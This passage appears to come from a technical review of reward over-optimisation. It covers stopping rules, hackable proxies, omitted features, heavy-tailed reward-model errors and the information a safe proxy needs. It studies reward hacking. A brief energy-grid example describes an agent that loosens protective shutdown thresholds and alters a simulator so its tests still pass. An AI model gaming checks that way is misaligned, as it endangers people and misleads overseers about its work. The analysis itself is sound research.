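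In the triangle, the softmax curve bends towards the edge without touching it, and its true return peaks at 0.58 instead of 0.632. Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024) show in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* that curves of this kind, the solutions of an entropy-regularised linear programme, follow steepest ascent if distance is measured in the Fisher–Rao metric. In this metric, the squared length of a small change v in a policy's probabilities μ is Σ v²/μ, so a change of 0.01 counts as a longer move if the action is rare. The path never reaches a face in finite time, so it bends smoothly instead of turning a sharp corner.

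For a single decision, the cosine of the angle between two rewards in this metric is their correlation under the current policy, so the angle changes during training. In the three-action example, it is 48° at the centre, 90° where the true return peaks, and about 172° by α = 0.1. The basic explanation therefore still holds in this metric. Both rewards are low for the behaviour that training removes first, but they rank the remaining behaviour differently.

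Tasks with several steps are more complicated, because Müller and colleagues use the entropy of the whole occupancy measure, while MCE training uses the entropy of the action choices. They note that their argument extends to many other metrics, so an MCE path may well be steepest ascent in a different metric. A Boltzmann-rational path can't be steepest ascent in any metric, because its proxy return sometimes falls as pressure increases, as in the earlier example with 100 buttons.

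### Starting from a language model

A language model doesn't start at the centre of the polytope. It starts from a reference policy that already makes some outputs far more likely than others. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
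| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The projected angle between these rewards is exactly 90°, so steepest ascent in the ordinary metric would leave the true return unchanged until the policy reached an edge. But under the starting probabilities the correlation is 0.88, an angle of 29°. Training with a KL penalty raises the true return from 0.74 to about 0.86, mostly by replacing output 2 with output 1. An experimenter could not have predicted this rise from the projected angle alone. With more optimisation pressure, output 3 takes over and the true return falls to 0.40.

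The proxy reward can also fail to be concave in the distance the policy moves. Suppose that outputs 1 and 2 start with probabilities of about one half each and output 3 with one in a million, and that their proxy rewards are 0.1, 0 and 1. Training with a KL penalty first shifts probability from output 2 to output 1, which raises the proxy reward by about 0.07 per unit of ordinary distance. When the penalty coefficient α drops to around 0.065, probability shifts to output 3, and the gain rises to about 0.7 per unit. A rare output with a very high proxy reward can thus make the proxy rise faster late in training, whereas the theory of steepest ascent implies diminishing returns. Karwowski and colleagues derive their stopping rule from concavity, so their derivation does not cover such cases.

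### Training moves parameters, not occupancies

Neural networks add another complication, because training adjusts parameters that each affect behaviour in many states. The natural policy gradient partly corrects for this by measuring each step by its effect on the policy. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2023) studies policies whose log-probabilities are linear in their parameters, apart from the normalising term. It shows that natural-gradient training follows a Fisher–Rao path with an error term, which disappears if the parameters can represent the required change exactly. Müller and colleagues describe PPO, an algorithm widely used to train language models, as a relative of the natural policy gradient, so practical training is at least loosely connected to these paths. The size of the error term in a real network is hard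 to estimate.

The order in which a network discovers things can produce a peak in the true reward that the path of steepest ascent doesn't have. In the discussion under the post by Karwowski and colleagues, a commenter imagined an agent that plays a Mario game and earns proxy reward for moving right. At first it presses buttons at random and stays near the start. A little training makes it run right and fall into the first pit, and more training teaches it to jump. A true reward for falling into pits would therefore rise and then fall. Another participant replied that the commenter was probably thinking of gradients in policy space, while following gradients in occupancy space in effect assumes some foresight. Steepest ascent in the polytope can shift weight directly towards complete runs in which Mario jumps the pit, whereas a network that learns by trial and error has to discover the pit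 before it can learn to clear it.

The commenter who doubted that language-model training resembles value iteration also doubted that it resembles gradient ascent in the polytope. This is a serious objection to the account of the path, but less so to the polytope itself, because J = η·R holds for any policy, however it was trained, and maximising a proxy exactly still leads to a corner. The long first stretch on which a good angle guarantees improvement may not carry over to language models. For most prompts, a language model gives nearly every possible output a negligible probability, so it starts very close to a huge number of faces, and the guarantee might cover only a tiny step in the ordinary metric. A network may also be unable to represent much of the polytope, so its path could bend because of its own limits and not because of a face.

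### What would count as evidence

If the geometric account describes a real training run, the true reward should turn down when the policy has nearly run out of behaviour that both rewards score badly. The proxy reward gained per unit of policy movement should drop at about the same time. A researcher could check this by sorting outputs from successive stages of training into types and tracking how often each type appears. If the true reward turned down while plenty of such behaviour remained, and the proxy reward jumped at the same moment, a newly discovered loophole would be the more likely cause.

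Experiments can also track the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. *Better Call Reward* measures it over a moving window of recent outputs and calls it the "Goodhart Divergence Metric". The paper treats values near 1 as healthy and a drift to 0 or below as a sign of over-optimisation. The metric has some theoretical support, since this correlation is zero at the peak of the softmax curve. It could mislead when there are many prompts, because easy prompts may score well on both rewards and hard ones badly on both. The overall correlation would then stay positive even if the proxy preferred the worse answer to every prompt. Comparing several answers to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

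A good fit to a curve is weaker evidence, because quite different accounts can predict similar curves. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxy reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. They found that the gain in gold reward grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the reference policy. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They compare the process to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many random draws, so the information in the data limits the gain. This account is compatible with the geometry, since choosing one response is itself a linear problem over a polytope. But the formula doesn't refer to faces or turns, so its good fit isn't evidence that training follows steepest ascent.

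The most direct test of whether the geometric account describes neural-network training would return to small environments, where an experimenter can calculate the path of steepest ascent exactly. The experimenter would train a neural network on the same proxy and check whether its true reward peaks near the same policy and whether the same actions have disappeared by then. Agreement would not establish that the account holds for language models, but a clear mismatch, even in a small grid, would make it much harder to defend.

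## Stopping before the true reward can fall

A designer can calculate how quickly the proxy reward rises as the policy moves through the polytope, even without knowing the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues use that rate, along with an upper bound θ on the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward, to decide when to stop training. Training stops when the next step would lower the return under some reward within θ of the proxy.

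### Deriving the rule

Suppose the next step changes the policy from π_A to π_B. Let d be the difference between their occupancy measures, MR₁ the projected proxy, and δ the angle between d and MR₁. The proxy gain per unit of movement is

(J₁(π_B) − J₁(π_A)) / ‖d‖ = ‖MR₁‖ cos δ

where ‖ ‖ means length. The candidates for the true reward form a cone around the proxy, at angles of up to θ. The angle between d and a candidate is therefore at most δ + θ, and a candidate on the edge of the cone reaches this maximum. A step lowers the return under a reward if the angle between them is more than 90°. Some candidate therefore falls exactly when δ + θ > 90°, which is the same as cos δ < sin θ. Multiplying both sides by ‖MR₁‖ gives the stopping condition:

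proxy gain per unit of movement < ‖MR₁‖ sin θ

Training stops before the first step that meets this condition. No earlier step lowers the return under any candidate reward, so the true reward can't have fallen.

The argument compares two policies and doesn't depend on the training method. Concavity affects only how much possible improvement is missed by stopping early. If the proxy gain could speed up again after slowing, the rule might stop training too soon, but it would still stop before the true reward could fall.

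The theorem is stated for angles up to 180° but holds only up to 90°. Beyond 90°, sin θ shrinks again, so a worse proxy would get a lower threshold. Karwowski and colleagues also claim that the stopping point has the best worst-case return of any policy on a concave path. This can fail after the path has turned several times, because the candidate true reward whose return falls on the next step may be one under which the policy already does well. The worst-case return could then still rise.

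The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality and continues while the gain is below the threshold. Followed literally, it would stop at the random policy, because the gain is highest in the first stretch. It also uses the length of the whole proxy where the theorem uses the length of the projected proxy, which makes the threshold too high. The published plots show runs that stop partway, so the experiments presumably used the correct condition.

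### Worked examples

In the three-action example, ‖MR₁‖ is 0.779 and θ is 48.2°, so the threshold is 0.581. Along the path of steepest ascent, the proxy return rises by 0.779 per unit of distance in the first stretch and 0.071 in the second. Training therefore stops where the path meets the edge, with A at 53% and B at 47%. The true return there is 0.632, compared with 0.30 for the policy that maximises the proxy and 1 for always choosing B. Any bound between 5.2° and 90° gives the same stopping point.

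On the softmax path, the gain declines gradually and reaches the threshold at α ≈ 0.34, exactly where the true return reaches its maximum of 0.58. The two points coincide because a policy with three actions can move in only two dimensions, and the true reward here is the candidate that falls first.

The rule stops training too early when the true reward is on the other side of the cone. In the earlier variant, where the true return would rise to 0.94 without the rule, training stops at the same policy, with a true return of 0.55.

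The three-state example has a narrower margin. The angle between the true reward and the most distant proxy, calculated from the published reward tables, is 60°, which gives a threshold of 0.0914. The three stretches gain 0.106, 0.092 and 0.014 per unit. Training stops after the second stretch, at a true return of 2.24, and avoids the fall to 1.96. With a bound of 61°, it would have stopped one stretch earlier, at 2.12.

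### What the tests found

Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule to the Boltzmann-rational and MCE policies from their main experiment. The normalised drop height was zero in every run except 320 (about 1%), where numerical errors prevented a result. Given the theorem, this mostly confirms that the program worked. The rule used the actual angle, which the experimenters calculated from the true reward. A designer would have to use a looser bound and would usually stop earlier.

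The more informative result is how much true reward early stopping lost compared with training to the end:

| Environment | Mean loss, Boltzmann | Mean loss, MCE | Median loss, Boltzmann and MCE | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 43.8% | 44.5% | 42%, 44% | 14% |
| Gridworld, Path rewards | 40.5% | 41.2% | 37%, 36% | 62% |
| Gridworld, Terminal rewards | 31.0% | 28.8% | 22%, 21% | 21% |
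| TreeMDP | 21.2% | 20.1% | 9%, 10% | 49% |
| RandomMDP | 10.1% | 10.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 43% |

The published table lists the gains in the last column as negative minimum losses. In those runs, the true reward would have fallen so far that stopping early left the policy better off. At the other extreme, every type of environment had runs that lost more than 99%.

The mean loss across all runs was about 26%. A large loss was likely, because the true reward never fell in four-fifths of the original curves, and stopping early can't help there. Even when it did fall, stopping early didn't usually help. The line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to the curves with a fall gives an average loss of 39% for the smallest falls. It reaches zero only when the fall is about 0.21, and most falls were probably smaller than that.

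On random networks, half the runs lost almost nothing by stopping early. The cliff grids did worse, and there one commenter in the online discussion of the paper was nearly right in guessing that the rule would stop too early to be useful. Losses were smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method only where avoiding over-optimisation is essential.

### A limit on the loss

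They also give an upper limit on how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward, π*. For rewards scaled to length 1, with η₀ the occupancy measure at the start and ηₙ the one at the end, the limit is

J₀(π*) − J₀(πₙ) ≤ diameter − ‖ηₙ − η₀‖ cos θ

The diameter is the greatest distance between two points in the polytope, so no two policies can differ in true return by more than that. The last term is meant to be the true reward gained so far in training.

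At the stopping point in the three-action example, the limit is 0.83 in the original reward units, more than twice the actual shortfall of 0.37. The limit is looser still in long tasks. Karwowski and colleagues suggest 2/(1 − γ) as a crude estimate of the diameter, which is 200 when γ = 0.99.

The proof also holds only while the path is straight. After a turn, the true reward can rise by less than cos θ per unit, or fall. If training in the three-action example continues to A, the formula puts the shortfall at no more than 0.63, but the actual shortfall is 0.70. A safe version would subtract only the gain made before the first turn.

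### Paying for a better proxy

Stopping for good is wasteful if the designer can get more information about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues outline a scheme for using such information but report no experiment with it. The scheme relies on an oracle, such as a panel of experts, that takes the current proxy and returns a better one with a smaller bound on its angle. Training follows steepest ascent until the rule would stop it. The designer then consults the oracle until the next step is safe, and training resumes. This uses expert time only when the remaining uncertainty affects what the policy should do next.

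The proof that the scheme always ends at the best policy for the true reward has a gap. Suppose the oracle returns proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 0 for A, B and C, with a bound of 70° on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. If the true rewards are 0.9, 1 and 0, the angle is 65°, so the bound is valid. Steepest ascent goes straight from the random policy to A, and the true return rises throughout. The scheme then ends at A because the proxy return can't rise any further, but B has a higher true reward. The designer could avoid this by consulting the oracle again before accepting the final policy.

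### Where the bound comes from

If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues note that the result can be as bad as training with no stopping rule. In the three-action example, a designer who set θ at 5° would train all the way to A.

The snake farm example shows how this could happen. In the version with 99 ordinary actions, the correct bound is 23°. With that bound, training stops at a true return of 0.91, after the ordinary bad actions are gone but before the policy moves heavily towards the farm. So the rule protects against a proxy that breaks down in one place, which was Wentworth's main worry. But a designer who estimated the angle from the ordinary actions alone would set the bound at 0°, and the rule would never stop training.

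Random checks might miss the farm too. With 9,999 ordinary actions, an expert who examined 1,000 actions at random would have a 10% chance of including it. It therefore makes sense to add a safety margin by setting θ well above the estimate, although each extra degree may reduce the true reward. Any bound above about 0.6° is enough in the larger example, but the smaller one needs a bound above 5.6°.

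### Measuring movement in large systems

The rule also needs the distance between occupancy measures. In a small environment, the designer can solve linear equations for the occupancy measure η. The paper's formula omits the discount factor, without which the equations have no unique solution in a task that never ends. In a larger environment, the designer can estimate η from sample runs, which Karwowski and colleagues expect to be resource-intensive and noisy. Simple counting does not work for a language model because long answers rarely repeat across samples.

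*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead uses a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the behaviour of two policies. Its output gives an estimate of the ratio between their occupancies. This estimate can measure movement relative to a reference policy, with changes in rare behaviour counting for more, but it doesn't give the ordinary distance that the published rule uses.

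The proof also works for this other kind of distance, as long as the designer measures θ in the same way. For a single decision, cos θ is then the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, so experts could estimate θ by scoring a sample of that policy's answers.

In the earlier three-output example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the ordinary projected angle is 90°, so the published rule would allow almost no training. Under the reference policy the angle is 29°, and the modified rule stops KL-penalised training when the true return peaks at 0.86. The modified rule's weakness is that the samples used to estimate the correlation must include the rare, overrated answers. Output 3 is easy to find because it appears 2% of the time, but an exploit that appears once in a million answers would be hard to find.

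### Stopping when the proxy levels off

Several recent papers study stopping rules that don't need θ. One simple rule is to stop when the proxy reward plateaus. *Critical-State RL* (2026) tests this in a toy model with a proxy return of 1 − e^(−x), where x measures how far training has gone. The true return is the proxy return minus cx, so each unit of training subtracts c. The true return peaks when the proxy gain per unit drops to c. This is similar to the rule of Karwowski and colleagues, which compares the gain with a fixed threshold.

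With c = 0.15, the true return peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. Over 400 runs with noise added to the measurements, stopping when the true return no longer improved gave an average true return of 0.560, at step 9.2 on average. Stopping when the proxy no longer improved gave 0.547, at step 19.

The small difference depends on the choice of c. The proxy curve doesn't change with c, so the proxy levels off at the same time however much damage training does. With c = 0.45, the true return peaks at 0.19 around step 2. By the formula, it would be about −0.16 when the proxy levels off, which is worse than not training.

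The proxy may also keep rising long after the true reward has peaked. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a language-model run on medical questions that used checklists as the proxy. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

### Stopping on measurements of the true reward

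If the proxy curve can't show when to stop, the designer has to measure the true reward, or something close to it, during training. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared computers. The rule ends a job after two consecutive falls in a separate evaluation score and keeps the best saved version of the model.

The test used simulated training curves. In 60% of the simulated jobs that used human feedback, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the other 40%, the score kept rising until the end.

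| Stopping rule | Declining jobs stopped | Healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two falls in the evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 50% or 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |

Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%. The rule performed well partly because the simulated curve had the shape it is meant to detect, a single peak followed by a steady decline. Real evaluation scores may be less regular.

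*Better Call Reward* proposes a "Regret Gap" to track how far the proxy reward diverges from the true reward. It subtracts the gain in true reward, rescaled to match the proxy, from the gain in proxy reward. The scale comes from the first 10% of training, when the two rewards are assumed to rise together. If the true reward barely moves at first, as in that paper's legal-reasoning run, the scale will be mostly noise.

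A designer can also apply optimisation pressure without further training. In best-of-n sampling, a language model produces n answers and a proxy reward model picks the one with the highest score, so pressure increases with n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for that point using a set of answers scored by both the proxy and the true reward.

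The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which looks too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 40th and 60th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 1%, and 0 for the rest. The expected true reward is 0.21 at n = 1, 0.22 at n = 2, 0.09 at n = 8 and 0.63 at n = 100. It rises, falls and then rises again, so stopping at the first peak would miss most of the possible gain. A single turning point is a safer assumption when the average true reward rises and falls at most once as the proxy score increases.

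### Predicting the problem before training

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* shows that a less capable agent can benefit from a proxy, a result named "Goldilocks' law". This is a theoretical reason to expect that some safe level of optimisation exists, but a designer can't use it to find the limit for a particular proxy.

Before a training run begins, *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs will exploit the proxy. The starting policy alone is not enough to predict this, because a policy that rarely exploits the proxy at first may discover an exploit during training and quickly come to rely on it. The timing also depends on other parts of the training set-up, so the method learns from earlier reference runs how exploitation tends to develop.

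## What theory says about when a proxy is safe

A stopping rule limits how hard a policy trains on a flawed proxy. Theorists have also asked what properties a proxy needs for training on it to be safe. Almost no useful proxy meets the strictest standard. More proxies meet looser standards, but those standards depend on assumptions about the proxy's errors or about how hard the policy optimises.

### Unhackable proxies

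Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₀(π) > J₀(π′)

A proxy is unhackable if no available policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give the same return to two policies that differ in true return.

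Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and its return is the sum of the rewards for those rooms.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

In the second row, cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but less true reward (1 against 2). In the first row, cleaning the kitchen, which the proxy leaves out, can make up for at most one other room, so two options the proxy ranks differently may tie in true reward, but their order never reverses. Roughly, a designer can leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any one thing the proxy includes.

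The first "No" holds only if the robot cannot randomise. Suppose it cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else. Its proxy return and true return are both 0.5. If it instead cleans only the kitchen, every day, it has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the proxy is hackable.

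Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes all randomised ones, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same return or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. (Their abstract mentions only the first possibility.) The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state, but it holds for any transition probabilities.

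The proof uses the same idea as the earlier argument about the projected angle. If the angle is above zero, a policy that gives every action some probability can be changed slightly to raise the proxy return and lower the true return, so the proxy is hackable.

Ignoring policies with a low proxy return, or policies that randomise heavily, does not avoid this result. The remaining set still contains a small ball of policies, and the proof applies to any set that does.

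Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that if a set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The idea is to turn the true reward gradually into its opposite. At some point the order of two policies must reverse, and they tie just before it does. At the first tie, no order has reversed yet, so the reward at that point is unhackable.

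In the three-action example, the true rewards are 0.3, 1 and 0. Raising the reward for A doesn't change the ranking until A ties with B at 1. Proxy rewards of 1, 1 and 0 are therefore unhackable over the three deterministic policies, but 1.01, 1 and 0 are hackable because they rank A above B. The designer can't always choose which distinction to drop. In a task with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues give a ranking of the four deterministic policies in which a reward can tie the bottom two, but can't tie the middle two without either reversing another pair or tying all four.

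### Why a hackable proxy may do no harm

The proxy with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and C becomes hackable once the policy can randomise. Switching from choosing B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time to always choosing A raises the proxy return from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the true return from 0.9 to 0.3. Softened training keeps the tied actions A and B equally likely, so it never makes this switch and the true return only rises.

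Training on a hackable proxy need not lower the true reward, because hackability depends on which pairs of policies exist, and a training run passes through only one sequence of policies. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, nearly every blended proxy must have been hackable, because its projected angle was above zero, but the true reward fell in only 19.3% of the curves.

The definition is also stricter than it needs to be because it is symmetric. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return can make a proxy hackable, as can one with a high proxy return and a low true return. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward gives no credit for it. Simple behaviour that the proxy undervalues is more of a concern, because a policy could find it early in training and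 lose it later. They suggest two looser definitions for future work. One would ignore reversals that reduce true reward by less than some small amount, and the other would weight each reversal by its probability of occurring in training.

They also conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The first half follows from the theorem, but the second half seems too strong, since they acknowledge elsewhere that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem rules out only an imperfect proxy that would be safe under every possible course of training. A designer with an imperfect proxy therefore has to ensure safety in some other way, such as by limiting the policies or the optimisation.

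### Proxies that leave features out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that ignores some of what the designer values. They describe the state of the world by a list of numbers, called attributes, and a robot changes these numbers continuously. The designer's utility, which plays the part of the true reward, depends on all the attributes, and the proxy depends on only some of them. They prove that optimising any such proxy eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name, under these assumptions:

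- Utility increases with every attribute, and the proxy increases with every attribute it includes.
- The attributes compete for resources. A single constraint limits them all, and lowering one always leaves room to raise another.
- A large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level, the set of possible states at or above that level is closed and bounded.
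- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
- The proxy never changes, and the robot optimises it completely.

The proof starts with an arbitrary utility level u. By the third assumption, one state has the highest proxy value among the possible states with utility of at least u. From that state, the robot can move a small amount of resources from an omitted attribute to an included one. This raises the proxy, which ignores the loss. The new state has a higher proxy value than every state with utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore also ends below u, whatever level u is.

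The can-collecting robot illustrates this. Let x measure how many cans it collects and y how quiet the office is, both relative to a comfortable level. The robot's limited time means that x + y ≤ 0. The proxy counts only cans, but utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each further unit lost from either attribute lowers utility by more than the last.

| Cans, x | Quiet, y | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
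| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

A robot that starts in the top row first raises utility and then lowers it, which is over-optimisation. If it starts in the second row, it lowers utility from the beginning. The theorem covers both cases because it concerns only where optimisation ends.

The result depends heavily on the fourth assumption. If thick carpets kept y from falling below −0.5, the robot would end with a utility of −2.3, which is better than where it started in the top row. The third assumption makes the result apply to every incomplete proxy. If utility were x + 2y instead, a proxy that counted only cans would still do unlimited harm, but one that counted only quiet could do unlimited good.

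Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility is 16. It can rise to 20, with all four at 5, but ends at 14.1, with the first two near 7.1 and the others at zero. Utility falls after its peak, but the loss is not unlimited. Pushing diversity below zero would increase its square and so use up resources instead of freeing them, and the assumption about competition would no longer hold. An unlimited loss is also impossible in a finite MDP with γ below 1, because some policy has the lowest return.

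Each of the paper's two remedies removes one of the assumptions. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. This is hard to arrange, since the designer probably omitted those attributes because nobody could list them. Alternatively, the designer can revise the proxy as the world changes so that it includes the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resource. In the top row of the table, that figure is 2.7 for cans and 0.37 for quiet, so the proxy should count cans. The two figures are equal at x = y = 0, the best possible state, and the designer should stop the robot there.

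Revision works only if the robot moves slowly enough for the designer to keep up and doesn't waste resources. A wasteful robot could destroy a lot of quiet for a tiny gain in cans. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the best worst-case choice with such a robot is to switch it off immediately.

### Low error on the data, high regret after training

A learned reward may take every feature into account and still be wrong about rare cases. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that low error on the training data does not ensure low regret after optimisation. Regret is the shortfall from the best attainable true return. The error is an average over the training data, and training a policy on the learned reward changes how often each case comes up.

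Suppose a decision has a good action with a true reward of 1 and a bad action with a true reward of 0. The people in the data take the good action 99.9% of the time. A reward model scores the good action correctly at 1 but the bad action at 1.1. Its average error is 0.001 × 1.1, or 0.0011, which would be an excellent result in a test on similar data. A policy that maximises the model's score always takes the bad action, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

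Wentworth's proof that a nearly correct proxy loses at most 2ε can be adapted to this case. Let ε now be the average error on the data. For any policy, let κ be the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action and how often the action appears in the data. The policy's proxy and true returns then differ by at most κε, and the same steps as before give

regret ≤ (κ* + κ₁) ε

Here κ* is for the best policy under the true reward, and κ₁ is for the trained policy. In the example, κ* is about 1 and κ₁ is 1,000, so the upper bound on regret is 1.1, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee regret below 0.1, the designer would need an average error below about 0.0001. In longer tasks, occupancies replace action frequencies.

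A low enough error can therefore guarantee low regret in a small environment if the data cover every action. But a language model can give so many different answers that almost all of them are extremely rare in any data set. The ratio κ₁ can then be enormous, and the required accuracy would be far beyond what a designer could test.

A KL penalty helps by keeping κ₁ small. If the people in the data serve as the reference policy, then at α = 0.1 the trained policy takes the bad action only 0.3% of the time. It does so more than half the time only when α drops below about 0.014. If the reward model instead gave the bad action a score of 11, the average error on the data would still be only 0.011, but the policy would take the bad action 96% of the time even at α = 1, a penalty ten times as strong. The penalty's effectiveness therefore depends on how large the reward model's errors become as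 actions become rarer.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and considers how that error varies across the reference policy's outputs. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than exponentially. The paper shows that a policy trained with a KL penalty can then get a very high proxy reward with no gain in true reward. This doesn't happen if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward.

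Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, with a 1/x² chance of exceeding x. One output in a trillion then has an error above a million. A policy that moves 0.1% of its probability onto these outputs raises its expected proxy reward by at least 1,000, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its true return changes by at most 0.001. With even rarer outputs, the policy can gain more proxy reward at a smaller KL divergence, so no value of α prevents this over-optimisation.

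If the error instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with the same KL divergence could raise the average error by at most √(2 × 0.02), or 0.2.

The favourable result for light tails follows from the formula for the KL-penalised policy. Training multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(proxy/α), which equals exp(true/α) × exp(X/α), where X is the proxy reward minus the true reward. If X is independent of the true reward, exp(X/α) has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels. The policy's true return is then the same as if it had been trained on the true reward at the same α, and more optimisation pressure never lowers it. The cancellation requires the average of exp(X/α) to be finite, which a heavy tail rules out.

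Independence between the error and the true reward matters here at least as much as the tail of the error distribution. The errors in the three-action example are 0.7, −0.1 and 0, which have essentially no tail, but the true return still falls because the largest error belongs to an action that is much worse than B. Independence also seems unlikely for a real reward model, since an answer that exploits a flaw in the model will often lose some real quality as a result.

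Strictly speaking, a real reward model's error can't be heavy-tailed, because answers have limited length, so there are finitely many of them and the error has a maximum. In practice, the danger is that the model overrates a few answers so much that a penalty of ordinary strength can't offset the error.

### How much information a proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* analyses the safety of a proxy in terms of information. The designer chooses a reward for every possible outcome in advance, without knowing the environment. A highly capable agent then learns the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

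The paper calls the result catastrophic if the true return falls somewhat below an untrained policy's. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. Catastrophe in this model therefore comes from competent agents, such as a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

The paper works through a simplified case in which each outcome is safe with probability q and attainable with probability p, independently of each other. The agent in effect goes down the proxy's ranking of outcomes and brings about the first attainable one. The designer can't know which one that will be, so roughly the top 1/p outcomes in the ranking all need to be mostly safe. Making them safe with probability v requires at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

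(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, the designer wants a 90% chance of safety, and the agent can attain one outcome in a million. The term in brackets is then 8.5 bits, and the whole expression is 8.5 million bits, or about one megabyte. That is a lot to specify carefully, but hardly impossible.

The paper suggests a far larger figure for an agent that maintains a company's software. Each outcome is a full record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe, and the ranking might need millions or billions of safe outcomes. However, the bracket is the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. It reaches a terabyte only if about one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion outcomes is safe. Whether the required information is prohibitive depends mostly on q and p, and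 the paper does not measure either.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same reward. The result then depends on the chance that the agent can attain at least one outcome in a given group. The paper argues that this chance may be no larger than the chance that it can attain a single given outcome, assuming the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

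That assumption is doubtful for large groups. If a group contained a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent could attain at least one of them 63% of the time. The requirement in the example would shrink from 8.5 million bits to about 13. The real figure is presumably between the two, so the case for catastrophe depends heavily on how far a reward model can generalise from one outcome to another.

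Three further assumptions limit where the theorem applies. First, the reward depends only on outcomes, which excludes rewards for imitating particular actions. Second, the proxy stays fixed after the agent learns about the environment. Third, an outcome's value is unrelated to whether the agent can attain it, although outcomes close to the present state of the world may well be both safer and easier to reach.

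In the paper's energy grid example, an agent rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests could loosen the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who noticed this could correct the reward, but the theorem is about all the failures that nobody has noticed yet.

### Why limited capability can help

The paper's Goldilocks' law applies to an agent that a KL penalty keeps close to the best untrained policies. For any limit on the number of bits in the proxy, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than those policies.

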